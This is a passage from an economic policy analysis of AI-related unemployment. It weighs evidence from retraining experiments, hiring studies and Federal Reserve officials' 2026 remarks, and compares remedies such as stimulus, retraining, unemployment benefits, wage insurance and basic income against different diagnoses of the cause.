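Trainees may still have helped others find work. If a cashier learns to run computer networks and fills a job that would have stayed open, someone else can take the cashier's old job. But if the network job had ten other qualified applicants, one of them misses out on it. The trainee's earnings rise by the same amount in both cases.

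Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the trials provide no direct evidence on such displacement, though they expect it to be limited. The programs choose fields where demand is growing, so a qualified applicant who misses out on one job can probably find a similar one. Firms may also train too few people, because an insurer that pays for a clerk's course loses its investment if a rival hires the clerk. A program that fills this gap adds skills the economy lacks. These arguments are reasonable, but WorkAdvance enrolled people between 2011 and 2013, when US unemployment was still high, and displacement in France was worst under such conditions.

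The effect of training on earnings depended heavily on the sector. At Per Scholas, a WorkAdvance provider in New York that trained people for information technology, earnings rose by 31 percent. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup. More of them got jobs in those fields, but their earnings did not rise because the jobs paid little more than the alternatives. Jobs in information technology may pay well because the skills are scarce, or because firms pay more than they need to and choose from a long list of applicants. More training would ease the shortage in the first case, but in the second it would only add applicants for the same jobs.

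#### What screening does

The programs screen applicants. WorkAdvance providers required reading and math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level or higher, and attendance at interviews and information sessions. Researchers randomly assigned only applicants who had passed, so the control group was just as able and motivated as the program group, and selection does not explain the difference in earnings. But the results may not hold for people who would fail the screening, such as displaced workers with weak basic skills.

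The programs may also work partly by screening applicants. An employer who would normally ignore applicants without a degree may interview one whom a program has tested and recommended. People in the control group had passed the same screening, but no program recommended them to employers. To the extent that the recommendation gets trainees hired, they have moved ahead of other applicants without filling a skill gap.

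Two WorkAdvance providers unintentionally tested whether the training courses mattered. At first, they tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before any training, but they later trained almost everyone first. Earnings gains looked larger for people who joined later, which suggests that the courses did matter. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the experience the providers had gained by then could also explain it.

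Newer trials have had mixed results. A manufacturing program in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year, but four evaluations of health care programs found no detectable gain within about three years. In three of the four, people offered the program received little more training than the control group. The health care programs also seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did.

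### General programs for US job seekers

Far more Americans use the federal programs for laid-off workers and other adults. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* evaluated these programs in 28 randomly selected areas. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers randomly divided more than 34,000 job seekers into three groups. The first could use basic services such as job listings. The second could also get help from staff, including individual advice and skill assessments. The third could use all these services and apply for funded training.

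Access to funded training did not raise earnings over the next 30 months. Mathematica calls this result inconclusive because 41 percent of the people who could get only basic services and staff help took a course using other money, compared with half of those with access to funded training. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, this 9-point difference in enrollment would raise the group's average by only $90 a quarter, which is hard to detect.

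Among people with access to funded training who took a course for a specific occupation, only 41 percent found work in a related one. The rest may have chosen the wrong courses, or those occupations may have had too few jobs. Unemployment averaged about 8 percent in 2012.

Help from staff raised earnings by about $3,300 over three years according to government wage records, or by $7,100 over 30 months according to a survey. That is a large gain for an average of only 27 more minutes of individual help per person. However, the same kind of help displaced other job seekers in France, and the US job market was weak at the time. Mathematica concludes that the help was a good investment for society as a whole, which is true only if other job seekers did not lose about as much as participants gained.

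The trial can't show whether they did, because all three groups lived in the same areas and the study had no areas without the program for comparison. The main results also combine laid-off workers with other adults, many of whom had not worked recently, so they are an imprecise guide to what happens when an experienced worker loses a job.

### Long gaps on a résumé

Experiments can also show how employers judge applicants. For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2012), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent invented résumés to employers in 100 US cities and varied how long the applicant had been out of work. They sent 12,054 résumés to 3,040 job openings, according to *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. The longer applicants had been unemployed, the less likely employers were to invite them to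 an interview, and most of the decline came in the first eight months.

The decline was steeper in cities where jobs were plentiful. This helps explain why employers avoid people with long gaps, because the usual explanations predict different patterns:

- If people's skills decay while they are out of work, eight months should do about as much damage in any city.
- If employers simply rank applicants and prefer those with the shortest gaps, a long gap should hurt most where many people apply for each job.
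- If employers take a long gap as a sign that other firms have found something wrong with the applicant, it should hurt most where a good applicant would normally have found work quickly.

The results match the last explanation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all newly unemployed people are strong applicants. In a city with plenty of jobs, 40 percent of strong applicants and 20 percent of weak ones find work each month. After eight months, only 9 percent of those still looking are strong. In a city with few jobs, the monthly chances might be 10 and 5 percent. After eight months, 39 percent of those still looking are strong, so an employer who rejects everyone with a long gap in employment misses many strong applicants.

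How much a personal trait matters to employers depends on the job market. When jobs are scarce, employers ask for more education and experience, as job advertisements showed after 2008, but Kroft and colleagues found that they hold a long gap in employment against people less. If AI put many programmers out of work at once, employers who knew this would have less reason to doubt any one programmer's ability. Even if people with long gaps are rarely hired, this doesn't prove that they have lost their skills, since employers may only be guessing at their ability.

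However, Jarosch and Pilossoph, in *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, built a model that reproduces the fall in interview invitations and found that it had only a modest effect on people's chances of getting work, because many of the lost interviews would not have led to a job anyway. Employers' suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain most long-term unemployment.

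### Retraining people whose jobs AI can do

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines people in federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 whose previous occupations were exposed to AI. The most common of these occupations included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). The researchers matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job search, rather than assigning people to training at random.

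Training raised AI-exposed workers' earnings by about $1,470 a quarter, or roughly 15 percent of the average trainee's prior earnings. This gain was about 25 percent smaller than the gain for workers from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained $1,040, 29 percent less than those who trained for less exposed work.

In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute this mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and less to courses in skills that complement AI.

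People who trained for AI-exposed work gained less than other trainees, which fits weak demand for such work better than a shortage of AI skills. If that shortage were the main problem, one might expect them to have gained the most. But training for an exposed occupation doesn't necessarily include learning to use AI. Much of the data also predates ChatGPT, when the exposure scores mostly reflected older kinds of office automation.

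The study provides little evidence about unemployment, because it includes only people with earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three after it. If 100 clerks retrained and 40 found no work, the calculation would cover only the other 60. Caseworkers also had to approve people for training and may have favored those with the best prospects, which matching on past earnings and education can't fully correct for.

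These limits may partly explain why the gains look so much larger than in Mathematica's trial of the same federal system. The job market is another likely reason. Hyman and colleagues found that training helped mostly in the latest years of their data, when employers were short of applicants. They suggest that a certificate is most useful when firms consider people they would normally overlook. If so, training may help less in 2026, when firms are hiring slowly.

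They contrast this with a review of more than 200 evaluations, which found some evidence that employment programs work better when unemployment is high. Displacement could partly explain that result. In the French experiment, participants' advantage over others in the same areas was largest in weak labor markets, where the program did not raise total employment.

Neither version of the study measures what happened to people who did not train. If many clerks moved into less exposed work, they may have filled jobs that would otherwise have stayed vacant, or taken jobs from people already looking for that work. The 2026 experiment in which recruiters favored applicants with AI skills had the same limitation.

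### An experiment for AI

A government could adapt the French design to find out whether job seekers from AI-exposed occupations lack skills or whether there are too few jobs for them. It would choose a few hundred local labor markets and, in each, offer training to none, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the job seekers from those occupations. Researchers would then follow everyone looking for work in those markets for several years, including people who were not eligible for training.

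Training alone would not show why jobs were scarce, so the government could also randomly choose half of the places at each training share and send households there extra money to spend. Researchers would record local firms' sales as well as employment, vacancies and pay.

| | Skill mismatch | Spending shortfall | Fall in demand for human labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | Total employment rises and vacancies fall | Trainees gain, others lose and the total hardly changes | Trainees gain, others lose and the total hardly changes |
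| More spending | Vacancies and pay rise more than employment | Sales and employment both rise | Sales rise, but employment rises less the more of the additional work AI does |

Measuring how many people firms hire for each additional $1 million in sales would be especially useful. If industries that use AI heavily hired far fewer people per additional $1 million than they did before adopting it, more spending would be a weak remedy there. To find out how many jobs AI itself eliminates, researchers would also have to vary its use, for example by subsidizing AI tools for firms in randomly chosen places.

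The experiment would have to be large to detect displacement. In France, eligible people made up on average only 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising the share of them offered help from 25 to 75 percent raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 percentage points. Displacement would be easier to detect in an occupation where most applicants were eligible and most people accepted the training.

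Remote work also makes it harder to measure, by comparing places, how many jobs trained workers take from others. Only 17 percent of the eligible French graduates who found jobs had to move, so most of the competition was local. But a trained claims clerk in Ohio might take a remote job from someone in Texas, and the comparison would miss that loss. Medical secretaries who work on site would be a better group to study first.

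Even a well-run experiment would miss effects that all places share. The results would also take years, and by then AI might be able to do the work the trainees had learned.

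## What a wrong diagnosis costs

An experiment that could identify the cause of AI job loss would take years. In the meantime, governments and central banks have to set interest rates, benefits and training budgets, and they may misjudge the cause. A badly chosen training course wastes money and a trainee's time, but too much or too little spending can do far more harm, bringing years of inflation or unemployment to a whole country.

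The table sets each true cause against three possible responses. Bold marks the response that fits.

| True cause | More spending | Retraining | Income support or redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill mismatch | Pay and prices rise, and most of the open jobs stay open | **Fills open jobs and lowers unemployment** | Protects households, but the open jobs stay open |
| Spending shortfall | **Restores sales and jobs** | Changes who is out of work, but hardly changes how many | Protects households, and creates jobs if recipients spend more than taxpayers cut back |
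| Fall in demand for human labor | Raises sales but creates few jobs, and may raise prices | Helps some people while human work still pays, but hardly changes the total | **Replaces lost income, though not the jobs** |

Suppose ten of the town's 100 people are out of work, a worker produces $50,000 a year and a course costs $10,000. If weak spending is the cause and the town trains all ten, it spends $100,000 and still has ten people out of work. For every year it waits for the courses to succeed, it also loses $500,000 of output, five times what it spent on training.

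If the ten workers lack a skill and the government increases spending instead of training them, employers soon have fifteen jobs they can't fill rather than ten. They then bid for people who work elsewhere. Income support alone would let the ten pay their rent, but the town would again lose $500,000 of output a year.

If the real problem is a shortfall in spending, income support is the least harmful wrong response. Unemployed people spend most of what they receive, so benefits funded by government borrowing raise spending much as a tax cut would. Income support becomes a problem later if the program is permanent and the shortfall was temporary.

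When AI reduces employers' need for workers, extra spending may raise profits or prices without much hiring. A failure of retraining takes longer to notice, because each successful trainee looks like evidence that the policy works.

### Can lower interest rates cure AI unemployment?

In *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (February 2026), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook described a productivity boom in which output keeps growing strongly while AI puts people out of work. Central banks usually take rising unemployment as a sign of slack and cut interest rates. Cook argued that in such a boom, the extra unemployment might not be slack, and lower rates might not reduce it without adding to inflation. She thought education and workforce policy could address the problem more precisely.

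Cook's argument depends on why the economy did not produce more. Suppose output per worker rises by 4 percent in a year and sales, after inflation, rise by 3 percent. Employers then need about 1 percent fewer people, even though growth is strong. If firms could have produced 4 percent more with the same staff, another 1 percent of spending would have saved those jobs without pushing up prices, and the people who lost them count as slack. Cook is right if producing more would have required chips or electricity that were unavailable, or skills that the unemployed lack. Strong growth with rising unemployment is possible in both cases.

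Like Cook, Governor Michael Barr said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that monetary policy can counter a downturn but can't change the structural causes of long-run unemployment. He said officials may struggle to tell the two apart as events unfold, and that some parts of the labor market may change permanently while others do not. Barr described a possible "jobless boom" in which AI spreads so fast that much of the population becomes unemployable, but he expects the disruption to be painful and fairly short.

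Other officials doubted there would be much of a structural problem. Asia Business Daily's *Cook Warns "AI Will Weaken Demand-Side Monetary Policy"* contrasts Cook with fellow governor Christopher Waller and reports the view that AI may eliminate fewer jobs than many fear. In a February speech published by the Federal Reserve, Waller said there could be a credible case for another rate cut if new data showed the labor market as weak as in 2025. His reasoning assumes that lower rates can help when hiring is weak.

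Unemployment was 4.3 percent when Cook spoke and 4.0 percent in November, so the rise she described has not happened yet. Inflation has become the more pressing problem. In September, Fed officials voted unanimously to raise interest rates, and most expected another increase before the end of the year (Barrett, *Another interest rate hike could be coming before end of year*, 2026). San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly said on November 6 that she expected to have to tighten policy further, but she set no timetable (EconoTimes, *Daly Says Fed May Need More Rate Increases as Inflation Persists*, 2026).

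A week later, Daly described a "technology-driven growth boom" in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026), though productivity growth did not yet look as strong as after electrification. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, said on November 19 that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He had said a few days earlier that faster productivity growth could mean higher interest rates even if inflation fell, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. Cook had made a similar point about investment but added that rates might later have to be lower if AI shifted income toward well-off people, who spend less of it.

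On November 16 the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, outlined three "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", quoted in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best one, AI raises growth and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth stays above average, but automation and labor market frictions push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the last, AI falls short of investors' expectations, share prices fall and the economy slows.

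Unemployment rises in both of the bad scenarios, but lower interest rates are the standard remedy only for the crash. A central bank that watched only unemployment could cut rates in the other scenario by mistake. It would be able to tell the two apart by looking at growth.

Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data-center construction for faster price rises, as Rugaber (2026) noted in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. The construction has raised demand for chips, electricity and copper. If the Fed raises interest rates to fight inflation that began with AI, it will restrain restaurants and home builders as well as data centers, and could cause a spending shortfall in the rest of the economy. Borrowing for AI may already be making credit more expensive. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026)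 for September cite market commentary that listed heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure among the reasons for higher government bond yields.

### Too much stimulus, or too little

The best-known case of officials overestimating slack occurred during the inflation of the 1970s. Athanasios Orphanides, then a Federal Reserve economist, examined the figures policymakers had at the time. In *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* (2002) and related papers, he found that they had believed the economy was producing far less than it could. In 1975, contemporary estimates put output more than 10 percent below potential, but later estimates of the gap were much smaller. Officials also treated 4 percent unemployment as normal in the early 1970s, whereas later estimates of the natural rate were close to 6 percent.

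The Taylor rule, a common guide to setting interest rates, shows how much such an error matters:

interest rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its potential, so it is negative in a slump. With inflation at 6 percent and no gap, the rule sets an interest rate of 10 percent. If officials wrongly believe that output is 10 percent below potential, the rule sets a rate of 5 percent. Orphanides concluded that the Fed would have made much the same mistakes even if it had followed this rule, because it would have used the same wrong estimates.

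Inflation passed 14 percent in 1980. The Fed then raised interest rates to nearly 20 percent, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982. Some economists blame the inflation more on oil prices, political pressure from President Nixon, or a central bank that responded too weakly to obvious inflation. Even if they are right, the Fed could still have badly misjudged slack, the amount of unused labor and capacity in the economy.

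So far, an error about AI would be much smaller. Ahn and Carollo estimated that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 points since late 2022. Each point of unemployment corresponds to roughly two points of output, so a central bank that missed the rise entirely would misjudge the output gap by 0.4 points and set the interest rate 0.2 points off, which is less than one ordinary quarter-point move.

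Misjudging productivity could matter more. If AI had already raised the economy's potential output by 2 percent and officials had not noticed, the same rule would set interest rates one percentage point too high. *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, warns that this would hold back investment and hiring. But Warsh says that productivity growth has not yet clearly accelerated, so the Fed has little basis for lower rates.

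Too little stimulus also does harm, some of which outlasts the slump. Danny Yagan's *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019) uses tax records to follow Americans through the recession. For each additional percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, people who had lived in the area before the recession were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015. Unemployment rates had largely recovered by then, so a central bank watching only unemployment would have missed the damage.

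In *Long-term Damage from the Great Recession in OECD Countries* (2014), Laurence Ball compared estimates of what 23 economies could produce with the path forecasters had expected in 2007. The average loss, weighted by the size of the economy, was 8.4 percent. Part of that loss may only reflect forecasts that were too optimistic in 2007, the same kind of error that Orphanides found for the 1970s.

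Slumps also lower young people's earnings. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the gap took ten years to close. Graduates who can't find office jobs in 2026 may face a similar decade of lower earnings, whether the cause is AI or cautious hiring.

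The Fed would have risked this kind of damage after 2008 if it had acted on Kocherlakota's first diagnosis. In late 2026, unemployment is low and inflation is high, so a large stimulus is more likely than it was then to repeat the error of the 1970s. A crash in AI investment would quickly reverse that judgment.

### Training people for jobs that aren't there

When there are too few jobs, a training program can waste money and still appear to work, because most evaluations, unlike the French experiment, don't count losses to other job seekers. Officials may then expand the program and feel less pressure to create jobs.

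Trainees who don't find work are likely to blame themselves. The sociologist Ofer Sharone interviewed unemployed white-collar workers in the United States and Israel for *Flawed System/Flawed Self* (2013). Israelis mostly blamed the hiring system, while Americans came to think something was wrong with them. Sharone traced the difference to how employers in the two countries choose among applicants. A government that offers courses as the answer to a shortage of jobs gives people another reason to think the fault is theirs. If it also makes benefits depend on attendance, people who don't attend can lose them.

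Training can still make sense in a slump, when trainees give up less pay, as long as more jobs are on the way. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and takes six months, and the trainee could otherwise have earned $3,000 a month. The full cost is $28,000. If the course raises pay by $1,470 a quarter, as Hyman and colleagues estimated for AI-exposed workers, it takes almost five years to pay off. Someone who would have been unemployed for those six months gives up no pay, so the full cost is $10,000 and the course pays off in under two years. These figures count only the trainee's gain, some of which may come at the expense of other applicants.

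AI may also take over the work that a trainee has just learned to do. If that happens after three years, the trainee who gave up a paid job has recovered about $17,600 of the $28,000 and has to start again. Governments and charities spent years encouraging people to learn programming, for example, but Cook said demand had fallen most notably for coders. Barr expects AI to replace people who only wrote basic code, but to help experts and give beginners new abilities.

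In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr instead suggests teaching judgment and flexibility along with technical skills, though he calls this an instinct. The idea seems sensible, but a short course can teach spreadsheets more reliably than judgment. Shorter and cheaper courses at least waste less time and money if AI learns the skill too.

Employers avoid part of the problem when they retrain their own staff, because the job already exists. Barr cites a New York Fed survey in which far more firms using AI planned to retrain workers than reported layoffs or plans to hire less. Such retraining doesn't help people outside the firm, who are the ones having trouble in 2026.

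### Unemployment benefits when jobs are scarce

Governments usually set unemployment benefits by weighing how much they help people keep paying their bills against how much they reduce the pressure to find work. *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, 2018) adds another effect, which is that when one person searches less, other job seekers face less competition.

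The calculation changes if jobs are rationed. In case A of the town, employers offer 90 jobs to 100 people. If better benefits lead two of the ten unemployed to apply for fewer openings, others get those jobs a little sooner, and ten people are still out of work. Had the two searched harder, they would have been in what Landais and colleagues call a rat race, in which one person's gain is another's loss.

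Landais and colleagues measure this by comparing the effect of longer benefits for one person with the effect of longer benefits for everyone. Suppose longer benefits for one person would keep that person out of work for two extra weeks, but longer benefits for everyone would lengthen the average search by only one week. Half of the apparent harm disappears because competition for jobs eases. They call this share the elasticity wedge, which is 0.5 in this example. When the wedge is positive and jobs are scarcer than they should be, benefits should be more generous than the usual two-sided calculation implies. In a boom, when employers struggle to find staff, the same reasoning supports lower benefits.

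The wedge could also be negative, because better benefits may let people hold out for higher pay, and employers may respond by creating fewer jobs. Only data can show which effect is larger. Austria provided a good test in 1988, when it extended benefits from one year to four for many workers over 50 in certain regions. Rafael Lalive, Landais and Josef Zweimüller found in *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs* (2015) that similar workers in the same regions who did not qualify got jobs faster than before, because those who qualified searched less. This is the reverse of the French result, in which helping some people search harder hurt the rest.

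Ioana Marinescu used data from a large job website to study the long extensions of US unemployment benefits during the Great Recession. In *The General Equilibrium Impacts of Unemployment Insurance* (2017), she found that longer benefits reduced job applications but not vacancies. She calculated that the resulting drop in competition for jobs offset 39 percent of the effect on unemployment. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis later found, in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019), that the extensions raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues had argued that they did great damage by discouraging firms from creating jobs.

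The reasoning does not depend on why jobs are scarce, so it also applies to AI. But it offers only limited support for higher benefits across the United States in late 2026. Michaillat and Saez have since argued that the labor market works best with about one vacancy per unemployed person, and the actual figure is about 1.1. The case for higher benefits is stronger in occupations where this ratio has fallen.

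Ordinary unemployment benefits are poorly suited to a permanent shortage of jobs. Most states pay them for at most 26 weeks, and only to people with a recent work history, so a graduate who has never had a job receives nothing.

### If employers need fewer people for good

A lasting fall in demand for human labor would leave people with less income from work, whatever their training. The national accounts may show signs of this. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that workers' share of US income fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. But the decline began long before ChatGPT, and unusually high profits would lower the share even if employers needed as many people as ever. Barr said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far.

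Governments could pay employers to hire. In the version of the town where the wage is $100 a day, the 90th worker adds $100 to employers' revenue and each further worker adds $1 less. The 100th worker adds $90, so a subsidy of $10 per worker would get everyone hired. The main objection is the cost. Subsidizing all 100 workers takes $1,000 a day and creates ten jobs, so each additional job costs $100, as much as the whole wage. Subsidizing only the ten new jobs would cost $100 a day, but employers could dismiss existing staff and rehire to collect the subsidy. The subsidy needed also grows as AI improves. If a machine did the work for $5 an hour, employing a person at $25 would require a $20 subsidy, which is mostly income support conditional on working.

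Slower automation would keep more of the existing jobs. A small tax on automation stops only the machines that barely save money. If a receptionist costs $100 a day and an automated phone menu costs $97, a $5 tax on the menu saves the receptionist's job at a cost to the economy of $3 a day. The tax would not stop an AI system that does the work for $30. Slower automation also gives people time to retire or move, and the Swedish workers in gradually shrinking occupations lost much less than people in mass layoffs.

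The main objection to taxing automation is that no tax office can define it. A spreadsheet replaces clerks too, and a firm that never hired anyone has no replaced workers to report. Governments could instead remove the existing tax incentive to automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labor at roughly 25 to 34 percent and equipment and software at about 5 to 10 percent. Governments could narrow that gap without defining automation, though this would also discourage the use of machines that help workers.

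Shared ownership of capital would let automation proceed and give everyone part of the profits. Ownership is now very unequal, and Barr notes that the poorer half of US households hold less than 3 percent of wealth. But the fund would have to be very large. Paying each of about 270 million adults $10,000 a year from a 4 percent return would take $250,000 per person, or about $67 trillion, roughly twice what the country produces in a year. A government could buy shares most cheaply before the gains from AI arrive, but it would then have to guess where those gains will go. In an August speech published by the Federal Reserve, Warsh listed among the unknowns how much would go to AI labs, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much to other businesses and consumers.

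The remaining possibility is income that does not depend on work. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output, before subtracting savings from any programs it replaced. It would also lead some people to work less. In a US trial by the research group OpenResearch, low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years worked one to two fewer hours a week than a comparison group.

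If a basic income leads people to work less, how much that matters depends on whether jobs or skills are scarce. If there are too few jobs, someone who works less leaves room for someone else, but if employers can't find people with the right skills, the work goes undone. A basic income is therefore much easier to defend after demand for human labor has fallen than before, and a country that introduced one too early would be spending money to address a job shortage it didn't have.

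### Acting without a diagnosis

Some policies do reasonably well whichever cause is at work. None is the best response to all three.

| Policy | Skill mismatch | Spending shortfall | Fall in demand for human labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits that last longer when jobs are hard to find | Give people time to train, but may delay their return to work | Add spending when the economy needs it | Cover living costs for a while, then run out |
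| Wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay lost in a lower-paid new job | Encourages people to change occupation | Helps recipients, partly at other applicants' expense | Helps while human work still pays |
| Training tied to a firm's promise to hire | Fills the open job | Few firms take part, so little goes to waste | Few firms take part, so little goes to waste |
| Public jobs | Provide work, but may keep people from training for open jobs | Provide work until firms hire again | Provide work for as long as taxpayers will fund it |

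*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, studied a US program for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. The program covered up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Eligible people returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the program paid for itself through taxes and lower benefits. The study compared individuals, so it can't show whether eligible people took jobs that others would have had.

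A small trial of public jobs in the Austrian town of Marienthal guaranteed work to everyone who had been unemployed for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* that long-term unemployment there almost disappeared and that participants were better off in other ways too. But a trial in one small town can't show how a national program would affect private hiring.

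When benefits expand automatically, nobody has to agree on a cause first, but the design of the trigger matters a great deal. Under US law, extra weeks of benefits begin in a state when unemployment among insured workers reaches 5 percent and is well above its recent level. States can also choose a trigger based on a total unemployment rate of 6.5 percent. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed sending payments to households when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year.

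Neither kind of trigger responds well when hiring is slow but layoffs are few. National unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, while 25.5 percent of unemployed people in July had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks. A trigger based on the job-finding rate would have activated. When that rate falls, more people are still looking for work when their benefits run out. Monthly state figures are noisy, so this trigger would have to use averages over a longer period.

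US policy so far leans toward retraining. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, told the Department of Labor to help pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI. Since July 2026, students have been able to use federal Pell Grants for courses as short as eight weeks, but only for programs that place at least 70 percent of their graduates in jobs. That rule should weed out useless courses, but it can't show whether graduates took jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

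Members of Congress have proposed measures that would suit other diagnoses. Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. In a 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff called for a tax on robots, a 32-hour week without loss of pay and more employee ownership. Congress has already created investment accounts for children, and the government deposits $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028. At a return of 5 percent after inflation, that deposit would be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18, which is far too little to replace a wage.

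A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would improve the evidence by requiring large companies to report jobs they cut or decided not to fill because of AI. Data on the jobs they decided not to fill would be especially valuable, because existing records contain almost no information about hiring that never happens. But a manager often can't say whether AI or weak sales was the reason, and some firms may prefer to attribute cuts to AI that they would have made anyway.

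Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet have proposed extra weeks of unemployment benefits that start automatically as a state's unemployment rises, along with $250 a week for job seekers who don't qualify for ordinary benefits, such as new graduates. Under any of the three diagnoses, the weekly allowance would reach the people having the most trouble in 2026, but the extra weeks would not, because they depend on the state's unemployment rate.
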